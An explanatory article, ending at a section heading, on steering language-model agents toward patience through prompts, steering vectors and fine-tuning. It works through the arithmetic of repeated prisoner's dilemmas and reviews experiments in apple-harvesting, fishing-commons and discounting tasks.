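# Steering language models toward patient cooperation, and whether it lasts in repeated play with other agents

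## Why patience can support cooperation, and when it cannot

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained on text, chooses what to do. The model receives a written description of a situation and outputs its choice as text. Researchers have built such agents for commerce, financial trading and diplomacy, where they meet other agents with their own goals. Many of these meetings are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate.

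Patience, the degree to which an agent accepts less now for more later, can support cooperation. An agent that will meet the same partner again has a selfish reason to treat it well now, and the reason gets stronger the more weight the agent puts on the future. Steering a model to look further ahead should therefore sometimes make it cooperate. Game theorists worked out the conditions long before language models existed, and the arithmetic is short enough to show in full.

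### The games

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the best-known social dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about two arrested accomplices that gave it its name. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, use the payoffs that they call canonical (the row player's comes first):

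| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 points rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. A player who cares only about its own points in this one round should therefore defect whatever the partner does. Two such players get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

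Other games put the same conflict in different clothes. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, use versions small enough to state in full:

- In the public goods game, three players each hold one point and may put it into a pool, which grows by half and which all three then share equally. A contributed point returns only half a point to the contributor, so keeping it pays, yet everyone ends with 1.5 if all contribute and with 1 if nobody does.
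- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to invest with a partner while the partner decides whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing bring 10 each, but a partner who keeps everything gets 20 and leaves the investor with 0. If the investor holds back and the partner would have shared nothing, both get 4.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 dollars. Both receive the lower claim, except that the lower claimant gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 2. It pays to undercut a claim of 5 with 4, then 4 with 3, and so on down to 2.

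In a shared-resource game, or tragedy of the commons, players also draw on a supply that can run out. For example, each farmer prefers to graze a cow on the common pasture, but the pasture fails if too many do.

In the trust game, the partner does better by keeping the money whatever the investor does, but the investor does better by investing if the partner is going to share (10 against 6). A selfish investor's choice therefore depends on what it expects the partner to do. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models mostly take the selfish option when they play the four games in their comparison only once.

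### When retaliation makes cooperation pay

Now suppose the same two players meet repeatedly and both can see past moves. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away is weighted by d², one three rounds away by d³, and so on.

Suppose the partner follows a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: it cooperates until the player defects once, and then it defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns

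3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

Defecting earns 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, since after the betrayal the player can do no better than defect as well:

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperation is worth keeping up when 3/(1 − d) is at least 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, or d ≥ 1/2. Betrayal gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in each later round, so a player benefits from it only if all the later rounds together matter less to them than the present one, that is, when d is below 1/2.

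With d = 0.99, cooperation is worth 3/0.01 = 300, while defection is worth 5 + 0.99/0.01 = 104. With d = 0.4, defection is worth more, at about 5.7 compared with 5 for cooperation.

Tit-for-tat is more forgiving than grim trigger, but it sustains cooperation only if the other player is more patient. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. A player can exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − d²). Steady cooperation does at least as well when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5/(1 − d²), which simplifies to 3(1 + d) ≥ 5, or d ≥ 2/3. A player with d = 0.6 would therefore cooperate with a grim-trigger partner (7.5 against 6.5) but exploit a tit-for-tat partner (7.8 against 7.5). Making an agent more forgiving in this way shortens feuds, but it also raises the patience its selfish partners need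 before cooperation is in their interest.

These thresholds depend on the payoffs. Against grim trigger, d must be at least the gain from betraying a cooperator (5 − 3) divided by the gap between betrayal and mutual defection (5 − 1). Against tit-for-tat, d must be at least the same gain divided by the gap between mutual cooperation and being the only cooperator (3 − 0). Tewolde and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in their prisoner's dilemma. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of long repeated games between language models, uses 300, 200, 100 and 0. With either set of payoffs, both thresholds are 1/2.

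The discount factor d can also be read as a fixed probability that another round follows, because a payoff that may never arrive counts for less in exactly the way a discounted payoff does. If a player both discounts and faces an uncertain future, the two numbers multiply. A builder can use steering to change how much the agent discounts, but not the probability of another round. Suppose that probability is 0.8, as in Tewolde and colleagues' main experiments. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent facing grim trigger must then weight the next round, if it comes, at 0.625 or more to have reason to cooperate, and an agent facing tit-for-tat must weight it at about 0.83 or more. If the probability is 0.4, no amount of patience is enough against either strategy.

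Liu and colleagues set the continuation probability at 0.99. A short expected game does not explain any breakdown of cooperation in either team's prisoner's dilemma.

### One equilibrium among many

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium when d is at least 1/2. The folk theorem generalises this result. If players are patient enough, they can sustain, in an equilibrium of the repeated game, any average payoffs that they could produce together and that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove a version for their own games, showing that players can sustain any combination of actions that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the single round, provided the continuation probability is high enough.

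Their version uses a stricter notion, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies must remain best replies after any history, including histories the strategies would never produce themselves. Grim trigger meets this standard in the prisoner's dilemma when d is at least 1/2, but tit-for-tat generally fails it. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake, they take turns retaliating, and each alternates between payoffs of 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 a round. A sufficiently patient victim would have done better to ignore the mistake. Two grim-trigger players lose more from a mistake, because both then defect forever and get 1 a round.

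The weak point of the folk theorem is the phrase "some equilibrium," which covers many outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem gives the prisoner's dilemma an equilibrium for every possible share of rounds in which both players cooperate, from none to all. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every discount factor. If the partner always defects, each cooperative move loses a point and gains nothing in return. At d = 0.99, a player who always cooperates with such a partner gets 0, while defecting would have earned 100. Patience makes this loss larger, because a more patient player gives more weight to the points lost in later rounds.

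A partner who always cooperates also gives a patient, selfish player no incentive to cooperate. The player can defect and take 5 in every round without retaliation, which at d = 0.99 is worth 500, against 300 for cooperating. Patience gives such a player a reason to cooperate only when the partner's cooperation is conditional, meaning that the partner cooperates with those who cooperate and stops cooperating with those who do not.

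The best opening move therefore also depends on what the player expects of its partner. Suppose the player assigns probability q to a grim-trigger partner and the remaining probability to one that always defects. Opening with cooperation loses 1 point against the defector, the difference between scoring 0 and 1 in the first round. Against the grim-trigger partner, it gains the difference between the two totals worked out above. At d = 0.99 that gain is 196, so cooperation is the better opening whenever q exceeds 1 in 197, or about half of one percent. At d = 0.6 the gain is only 1, so q must exceed one half. A more patient player therefore needs much less trust in its partner, but it still needs some, because at q = 0 no discount factor is high enough to make cooperation the better opening.

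### When the players know the last round

The argument for cooperation also requires that the game have no known limit on its length. If both players know that it lasts exactly ten rounds, both defect in the tenth because nothing follows it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, since the tenth will bring defection whatever they do, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is called backward induction, and it implies that constant defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, however patient the players are. The same result holds if both players know only the maximum number of rounds.

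Liu and colleagues capped every game at 500 rounds, but they told the agents only about the 99% chance of another round, so the agents had no known last round to reason back from.

Human players seem not to follow backward induction very far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds. Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is equally certain about them, and so on, and to stay certain even after watching the other cooperate for a long time. A slight suspicion that the partner might reciprocate can make it rational to cooperate for most of the game.

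### Three different things to change

An agent can look ahead, care about others or expect others to cooperate, and it can do any one of these without the other two. In the arithmetic, d represents looking ahead and q represents expecting conditional cooperation. No term represents caring about others, because the players so far have wanted only their own points.

If an agent values its partner's points at a fraction w of its own, then in a single round against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when w exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so w only needs to exceed 1/4. An agent with w above 2/3 therefore cooperates with any partner, even in a one-round game or a known last round, without needing patience or trust. It also keeps cooperating with a partner who always defects, giving that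 partner 5 points a round.

By contrast, a patient agent may cooperate reliably even if it cares nothing for its partner, provided that it expects retaliation if it defects and foresees no end to the game. Tewolde argues more generally in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that repetition can support cooperation among agents that pursue only their own payoff. He also cautions that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not show that a language model will recognise it, select it, or carry it out correctly, which applies to every calculation above.

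Experiments often change more than one of these properties at once. The standard prompt that Liu and colleagues gave their agents includes an instruction to maximise total payoff over the long run, which relates to looking ahead. It also includes a reminder that the partner will see each move and may respond to it, which relates to what the agent expects. If an agent cooperates under that prompt, its cooperation alone doesn't show whether the instruction or the reminder caused it, and is no evidence that the agent cares about its partner.

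### How to change a model

The simplest way to change an agent is to edit its prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. A builder can tell the agent to think about distant consequences, or tell it that it is a generous person. This needs no access to the model's internals.

The next method needs access to the model's internals. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the token's current list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the current list. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns it into probabilities for the next token.

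Since every layer works by adding to the residual stream, an experimenter can add something too. A steering vector v is a list of numbers of the same length as the model's own, and the intervention at a chosen layer is

h′ = h + a·v,

where h is the residual stream before the change, h′ the residual stream after it, and a the steering strength. The layers above then carry on from h′. With h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v = (0, 1, 0) and a = 2, the result is (0.2, 1.0, 0.5); a real model has thousands of entries where this example has three. A negative a pushes in the opposite direction, and an a of zero restores the original model exactly. Very large values tend to wreck the text.

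A common way to find v is to run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as patient and impatient answers to the same questions, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. The resulting vector captures whatever differs between the sets, so if the patient answers are also kinder, it will include kindness as well as patience.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers its layers compute with. The builder trains the model further on chosen examples until its output resembles them, and the change lasts without a special prompt or added vector. A variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Liu and colleagues used it to train a model on examples of forward-looking reasoning.

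Tewolde and colleagues object to prompting and fine-tuning alike that they depend on users or model providers who choose to apply them. The objection extends to steering vectors. A builder controls its own agent and usually not the agents it will meet, which is why the work has to go through four steps:

1. Choose what to change: how far the agent looks ahead, how much it cares about others, or what it expects of them.
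2. Change it with a prompt, a steering vector or fine-tuning, and keep an unmodified copy of the agent for comparison.
3. Test the agent alone. A choice between a small payoff now and a larger one later measures patience with no partner in the picture. Dividing points with a stranger whom the agent will never meet again measures caring, and predicting a partner's next move measures expectation. It makes sense to run all three tests even when only one property was the target, since the intervention may have moved the others.
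4. Test the agent among others, over many rounds: against fixed opponents, which are scripted players whose rule does not change, then against copies of itself, in mixed groups and with changing partners. The same patient agent that earns 300 with a grim-trigger partner should defect from the start against one that it knows will always defect, so a cooperation rate means little without a description of who was on the other side.

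## Making an agent consider future consequences, by prompt and by vector

In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tried to change how far ahead an agent looks, using either a prompt or a steering vector. They built both from the same questionnaire and tested them in the same games, so their results allow a fairly direct comparison of the two methods.

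The questionnaire measures consideration of future consequences (CFC), which the psychologist Alan Strathman and colleagues defined in 1994 as how much people consider the potential future outcomes of their current behaviour. Five of its 12 items describe a person who looks to the long term, for instance by giving up happiness now for a later result or taking a warning seriously even if the harm is many years away. The other seven describe a person who focuses on the present, puts convenience first, ignores warnings in the belief that someone will solve the problem before it becomes a crisis, and sees little point in making sacrifices today.

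### The questionnaire as a prompt

People who fill in the questionnaire judge how well each item describes them. Nguyen and colleagues instead gave the items to the model as a description of itself, changing "I only act to satisfy immediate concerns" to "You only act to satisfy immediate concerns." The long-term agent received all five long-term items under the heading "Your trait," and the short-term agent received all seven short-term items.

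The rest of the prompt contained the rules of the game, what the agent could currently see, its latest reward, a record of recent play, and a statement that the agent was motivated by earning as much reward as possible. The prompt ended with the start of an answer, "Based on my trait and motivation, my decision is," which the model completed.

None of the 12 items mentions other people, and the long-term agent had the same selfish goal as the unmodified one. In the earlier arithmetic, the prompt is meant to change d, the weight on the future, and leave w, the weight on the partner's points, at zero. But it may change more than d, because a model that reads about sacrifice and heeding warnings may start to play a generally conscientious character. The study did not test patience or generosity separately, so its results can't show whether this happened.

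### The questionnaire as a vector

With the second method, the agent gets the same prompt as an ordinary self-interested agent, with no CFC items in it. Nguyen and colleagues made the vector as follows:

1. They combined the items in pairs. Five long-term items make 10 pairs and seven short-term items make 21. An instruction to follow the trait when making decisions went around each pair.
2. They added a set of varied endings to every pair, so that the model met the same trait in many contexts. With 100 endings, for example, this would give 1,000 long-term texts and 2,100 short-term ones.
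3. They ran the model on each text and recorded the residual stream at the last token, for every layer from 20 to 60. The model continues writing from the last token, so the activation there can draw on everything before it.
4. They subtracted the average of a long-term activation and its short-term counterpart from each of the two, which should leave only what differs between them.
5. At each layer, they took the first principal component of the results, which is the direction along which the points are most spread out. This is the steering vector for that layer.
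6. During play, they added these vectors to the residual stream, with a different v for each layer and the same steering strength a throughout.

The formula for step 4 seems to contain a mistake. Both the conference preprint and the publisher's text give the mean of the long-term activation L and the short-term activation S as ½(L − S), but it should be ½(L + S).

The sign can determine whether the vector captures the trait or the ending. Suppose activations have only two entries, the first reflecting the trait and the second the ending. Let L = (3, 7) and S = (1, 7) with one ending, and L = (3, −7) and S = (1, −7) with another. Subtracting the true mean leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for both endings, so the points spread along the first entry and the vector captures the trait. Subtracting half the difference, which is (1, 0) for both endings, leaves (2, 7), (0, 7), (2, −7) and (0, −7). These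 points spread mostly along the second entry, so the vector would capture the ending.

Since the vectors did change how the agents harvested, the code probably used the sum, and anyone rebuilding the method should use it too. They will also have to decide how to pair the texts, because the formula matches long-term texts with short-term texts one to one, but there are about twice as many short-term texts and the paper doesn't explain the matching. Finally, they will have to check which direction makes the agent more far-sighted, because a principal component has no natural sign: (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie on the same line.

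### The apple game

The main test was Common Harvest, a game in which two players collect apples from two regions. At each time step, a player can move to either region, collect an apple from its current region, or wait. Each apple is worth 5 points. The game ends after 50 steps, or earlier if both regions run out of apples. The step at which they run out is called the depletion time.

A region holds at most five apples, and the chance that a new one grows in a given step equals the number left divided by five. With three apples left the chance is 0.6, and with one left it is 0.2. Once none are left, the region stays empty for the rest of the game.

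Restraint can earn a player many more points here. Suppose a player is alone in a region with one apple left. Taking the apple earns 5 points and ends the supply. If the player waits, the second apple takes five steps to appear on average, the third another 2.5 and the fourth about 1.7. After roughly nine steps the region has four apples again, and from then on it produces about 0.8 apples, worth 4 points, per step. But if another player is in the same region and takes the last apple, waiting earns nothing.

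A player therefore has reason to leave the last apple only if it cares enough about later steps and expects the other player to leave it too. A late depletion time could reflect that patience, that expectation, or both. Even a player on its own should avoid stripping a region, so restraint in this game isn't in itself evidence of cooperation. Nguyen and colleagues report no single-player games, which would have shown how much of the restraint was ordinary resource management.

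They ran the two-player game 20 times for each kind of agent, using two open-weight models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. They show the rewards and depletion times as bars without the averages, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size. Self-interested agents emptied the regions early and earned little, and agents with the short-term prompt were even greedier. Agents with the long-term prompt held back when apples ran low, waiting or going to look at the other region, and the apples lasted longer.

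The vector also produced clearly different behaviour depending on the steering direction. The paper highlights that Qwen agents steered in the long-term direction made the apples last. It makes no such claim about Llama in this comparison, and it doesn't state the steering strength used. The game was also fairly short, at fifty steps, and a long-term instruction did not prevent cooperation from decaying in some much longer games.

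### How much the accompanying advice contributed

Every agent in this comparison also received advice that Nguyen and colleagues call a basic rationale. It was meant to prevent invalid moves, help the model cope with a long prompt, and prevent uncoordinated actions with irreversible effects. Emptying a region is such an action, so even the self-interested agents had some help with the game's central problem.

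The table shows how much this advice added to the two players' joint reward and to the depletion time, compared with runs without it.

| Agent | Llama: reward | Llama: depletion time | Qwen: reward | Qwen: depletion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | +8.0 | +6.85 | −1.0 | +3.8 |
| Short-term prompt | +4.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Long-term prompt | +30.75 | +0.3 | +43.75 | +10.0 |

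The advice added almost nine apples for Qwen agents that had the long-term prompt, but none for those without it. If these results hold up, I think the gain depends on both texts. The long-term prompt seems to give the agent a reason to wait, and the advice seems to help it recognize when waiting is useful. A builder who copies only the five questionnaire items should expect a smaller gain.

Llama's long-term agents earned about six more apples with the advice, but the apples lasted hardly any longer, so depletion time alone would not have shown the improvement.

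### Restraint that stops paying

The steering strength lets a builder adjust the trait by degrees, which is harder to do with a prompt. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the range in which each model still behaved sensibly and found it to be −0.6 to 0.4 for Llama and −5 to just under 5 for Qwen. A strength of 1 is therefore well within Qwen's range but far outside Llama's. Outside these ranges, the agents could misbehave, for instance by producing text unrelated to the game.

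They ran ten games at each strength within the range. Stronger steering in the long-term direction made the apples last longer with both models, but the reward did not increase to match. Above a strength of about 0.1, Llama agents left apples they could safely have taken, so restraint reduced their reward over three quarters of Llama's usable positive range.

When a region has all five apples, it is full, so waiting cannot add a sixth. Taking one apple earns 5 points and leaves a 0.8 chance of a replacement in the next step. A selfish agent should therefore take one, no matter how patient it is. If both agents waited for all 50 steps, they would get the best possible depletion time but a reward of zero.

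So the vector works differently from the discount factor d in the arithmetic. Raising d toward 1 makes a player better at trading present points for future ones, but never gives it a reason to give up points for nothing. The strongly steered agents seem to have become reluctant to harvest, whether or not harvesting did any harm. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that considering future consequences and making good strategic decisions are different abilities. A builder should use both reward and depletion time to choose the steering strength, since depletion time alone will favour an agent that harvests too little.

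Vectors also gave finer control than prompts in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), which tests both on a lottery task where agents choose between a safe option and a risky one with a growing reward. Unmodified agents switched to the risky option when its reward reached about 125 tokens (the game's currency), while prompted agents switched as soon as it passed 50. The steering used sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions found by a network trained to split activations into many rarely active, more interpretable parts. With moderate steering, agents began to switch gradually at around 75 tokens, and with stronger steering they switched more sharply at 65 to 70. The task concerns appetite for risk, not patience, so it supports only the claim about control.

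### Mixing far-sighted and selfish agents

An agent that holds back may simply leave more for agents that don't. Nguyen and colleagues put nine Llama agents into a larger version of the apple game, with up to ten apples in a region and up to 200 steps. They tested every mixture from one to eight agents with the long-term prompt, with the rest self-interested. Groups with more long-term agents collected more apples in total.

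The authors report only the group's total, which doesn't show how the points were divided among its members. Suppose a group of four selfish and five long-term agents earns 150 points (a made-up figure). The selfish agents might earn 30 each and the long-term agents 6, which would mean that the long-term agents' cooperation mostly benefits the selfish ones. Or the selfish agents might earn 15 each and the long-term agents 18, which would mean that the long-term agents are doing better.

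Even separate averages for the two types would not show whether an owner should want the long-term prompt, because an agent that switches from selfish to long-term also changes the group. The right comparison is between what an agent earns as the fifth long-term agent and what it would have earned as the fifth selfish one, with the other eight unchanged. If it earns less as a long-term agent, each owner has a reason to remove the prompt, although the group does better when everyone keeps it. The published result cannot rule out this social dilemma over which prompt to use.

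### Fish, pasture and pollution

Nguyen and colleagues also tested their agents in games where players can talk, based on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing game, five agents share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose privately how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and then discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

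The game lasts 12 months. The pasture game (sheep on shared grass) and the pollution game (factories on a shared river) use the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, using instructions meant to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. The best, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Most smaller models lost it in the first month. Llama-3-70B, which Nguyen and colleagues later used in their own version of the games, never got past the first month in any of the three games.

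Across 20 runs, groups with the long-term prompt and groups with the vector both made the resource last longer than self-interested groups did, and harvested more in total. They also talked more about sustainability and the long term. The agents with the vector had the same instructions as the self-interested agents, so the instructions cannot explain this change in their conversation. The change does make their restraint harder to explain, because an agent might hold back because of the vector or because the others have just persuaded it to.

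Nguyen and colleagues used the same games to test whether the CFC questionnaire was worth using. They compared the vector built from it with a second vector built from a single pair of sentences, one stating that the model prefers long-term benefits and the other that it prefers short-term benefits.

| Game | Total harvest, scale | Total harvest, one sentence | Rounds lasted, scale | Rounds lasted, one sentence |
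|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 289 | 123 | 7 | 4 |
| Pasture | 368 | 111 | 9 | 2 |
| Pollution | 302 | 108 | 10 | 2 |

Under GovSim's standard rules, a group that empties a full lake at once gets 100 tons, and a group that fishes perfectly for 12 months gets 600. If the same limits applied here, the one-sentence vector did barely better in the fishing game than emptying the lake at once, while the scale-based vector reached about half the maximum.

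A likely reason is that a single pair of sentences differs in only a word or two, so the resulting direction depends heavily on that wording. A direction built from many pairs depends less on the wording of any one. The comparison would be stronger if the paper reported whether each vector was tested at its own best strength, since the usable range can vary widely between vectors. The resource also lasted longer in the pollution game than in the pasture game but gave a smaller harvest, so longer survival did not mean a larger harvest here either.

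### Asking what happens if everyone does it

Piatti and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy based on universalization, the moral philosophers' term for judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that "if everyone takes more than" a certain amount, the shared resource will decrease next month. The program recalculated the amount from the current stock. For a lake with 60 tons of fish, it is 30 tons for the group, or 6 for each agent, because the remaining 30 tons then double back to 60.

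Excluding the cases that already lasted the full 12 months, the sentence lengthened survival by four months on average and added 29 units to each agent's harvest. The improvement may come from moral reasoning, as the method's name suggests, or from the safe limit, which the sentence also contains and which is the hardest thing to work out in the game. In separate tests, models that were better at calculating this limit also survived longer, and models choosing a harvest on their own picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. A prompt that gave the limit without mentioning "everyone" would help separate the two explanations.

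Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing game with three runs for each setting. Their results by model are more informative than the average:

| Model | Months survived, without → with the sentence | Harvest per agent, without → with (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 71.3 → 115.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 → 12 | 20.0 → 120.0 |
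| GPT-3.5 | 1 → 12 | 29.3 → 88.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 → 12 | 23.3 → 74.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 → 6.7 | 27.3 → 51.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 32.7 → 20.0 |

Without the sentence, GPT-4o preserved the lake but caught far less than it safely could, much like the strongly steered apple pickers. With the sentence, its catch rose by more than half. This suggests that the sentence helped by conveying the safe limit, since an appeal to restraint should not make an agent take more. Llama-2-13B, the weakest model in the table, gained nothing from the sentence.

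The universalization sentence can also be roughly compared with the CFC vector on Llama-3-70B. Five agents given the sentence caught about 370 tons over 12 months, compared with 289 tons over seven rounds with the vector. The two teams used different prompts, so the gap is only weak evidence that the sentence works better. Still, a builder whose agent overuses a resource should first check whether the agent can state the safe limit, since adding that number to the prompt is easier than finding a vector.

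Partners can also supply the catch limit. GPT-4o-mini overfished when it played with copies of itself, and DeepSeek-V3 did not, so Curvo and colleagues mixed the two. In one exchange, a DeepSeek agent proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent that had just caught 20 agreed. Groups with four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted all 12 months in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group of five, only one run in three lasted that long, and with three the lake collapsed in the first month. The agents first talk after the first harvest, so persuasion comes too late if enough of them overfish at the start.

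In an earlier, harsher test, Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into sustainable fishing, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted to the end fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and an equality index, on which 100 means that everyone earned the same, fell from 94.4 to 71.7. A similar index would have shown whether earnings in the nine-agent apple game were unequal, but not which agents earned more.

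These results are from 2024 and 2025, with models that developers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to how a current model would behave in the fishing simulation. Researchers still use the simulation. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B, to study how relationships between agents affect the group.

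### Giving the agent a different character

A prompt can also give the agent a persona, a short description of the kind of person it should act as. Tewolde and colleagues list prosocial personas and the long-term prompts of Nguyen and colleagues as common ways to make language models more cooperative. For personas, they cite Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell, who examined whether GPT models could act on prompts for altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness in economic games.

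Personas of this sort change the agent's goals. An altruistic persona should raise w, the weight on the partner's points. A competitive persona may push w below zero, so that the agent gains from its partner's losses. At w = −1 in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 0 to the agent (3 − 3), mutual defection is also worth 0 (1 − 1), and exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 (5 − 0). Such an agent should defect against a grim-trigger partner at any discount factor, because the mutual defection that follows is worth as much to it as mutual cooperation. Adding a long-term prompt to a competitive persona would therefore give the agent no reason to cooperate.

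Social Value Orientation, a measure from psychology, is close to w. It estimates how much weight people give to another person's welfare relative to their own, based on how they divide resources. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses it to build personas for the Centipede Game, where two players take turns choosing either to take the larger share of a pot and end the game, or to pass and let the pot grow. People with a more prosocial orientation tend to cooperate more in this game.

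The aim of that study is to make a population of agents behave like a population of people. A selfish persona is therefore successful if it plays the way selfish people do, so a good match with human behaviour shouldn't count as a gain in cooperation.

The Centipede Game should also distinguish the effects of a persona from those of a long-term prompt. If both players know which turn is the last, backward induction leads a selfish player to take the pot on the first turn, however patient it is, while a player that cares enough about the other's share may pass. A one-round prisoner's dilemma is a simpler way to run the same test. If an agent with the long-term prompt or the CFC vector cooperates there, the intervention has changed something other than patience.

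## Measuring and shifting how far ahead a model looks

A choice between money now and money later involves no partner, so it can separate patience from trust, which the apple and fishing games could not do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used such choices to compare models with people. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) used them to test a steering vector. Justin Shenk is an author of both papers, and both steer Qwen3 models, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated teams would be.

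### How steeply models discount money

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several models the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues used in 1999 to compare heroin users with other people. Each of its 27 questions offers a choice between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later, such as $31 today or $85 in 7 days.

The answers give a discount rate, k. Psychologists usually assume that a reward r that arrives after t days is worth r/(1 + kt) today. Someone who is indifferent between $31 today and $85 in a week has a k of about 0.25, since 85/(1 + 7 × 0.25) is roughly 31. Someone who takes the $31 has a higher k, and someone who waits has a lower one. Together, the 27 items narrow down k.

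| Who answered | k | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 |
| A Claude and a Gemini model | 0.0016 | $95 |
| People who did not use heroin | 0.013 | $72 |
| People with heroin addiction | 0.025 | $57 |

On this questionnaire, the models discounted the future five to eight times less steeply than ordinary people. But the result did not hold when Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the method. For each item, they kept the immediate amount and the delay fixed and varied the delayed amount, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched from "now" to "later." The median k at these switching points was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, which would make both models less patient than people.

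The figure for Qwen3-8B is unreliable because the search found a switching point for only eight of the 27 items. A missing switching point can mean that the model always takes the immediate money, however large the delayed amount on offer, or that it waits even when waiting earns nothing. Both happened in the experiments. When Qwen3-4B had to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week because the money was available immediately. When Qwen3-8B had to reason as a heroin user, it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately and explained that waiting might help with impulse control.

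That persona was meant to make the model impatient, and it worked on Qwen3-4B. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned first, it wrote about recovery and self-control and chose "later" on 22 of the 27 original items. The written reasoning was also a poor guide to the choice. In one answer, Qwen3-4B argued for taking $14 today and then chose to wait.

So a builder has to measure an agent's patience with the persona, the reasoning setting and roughly the kind of prompt it will have in use. It makes little sense to look up the underlying model's discount rate and assume that the agent will behave accordingly.

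### How patient a cooperator needs to be

Even the highest of these median discount rates, k = 0.057, would be low enough for cooperation in many repeated games. If the rounds of a prisoner's dilemma are a day apart, the next round's payoff counts for 1/1.057, or about 0.95, of today's. That is well above the thresholds of 1/2 for a grim-trigger partner and 2/3 for a tit-for-tat partner. It also exceeds the 0.83 needed with a tit-for-tat partner when the game has only a 0.8 chance of continuing.

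Those thresholds were derived for a weight that falls by the same factor every round. Under this formula it doesn't, but the conclusion still holds. Betraying a grim-trigger partner has no net benefit once the weights on the later rounds add up to 1, and with k = 0.057 the weights on the next two days alone add up to about 1.84.

Patience matters more when the rounds are far apart. With rounds a year apart, the ordinary human k of 0.013 gives the next round a weight of 0.17, while Qwen3-4B's questionnaire rate of 0.0025 gives it 0.52. An agent that negotiates annual contracts might therefore gain from being steered toward patience. If an agent defects when rounds are seconds apart, it probably has some other reason, such as what it expects of its partner, and more patience may not help.

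This comparison assumes that a model treats points in a game like money paid on a set date. Most of the games in these experiments have numbered rounds and no dates, and neither study tested whether a model discounts later rounds the way it discounts later payments.

### A patient model can still miss a deadline

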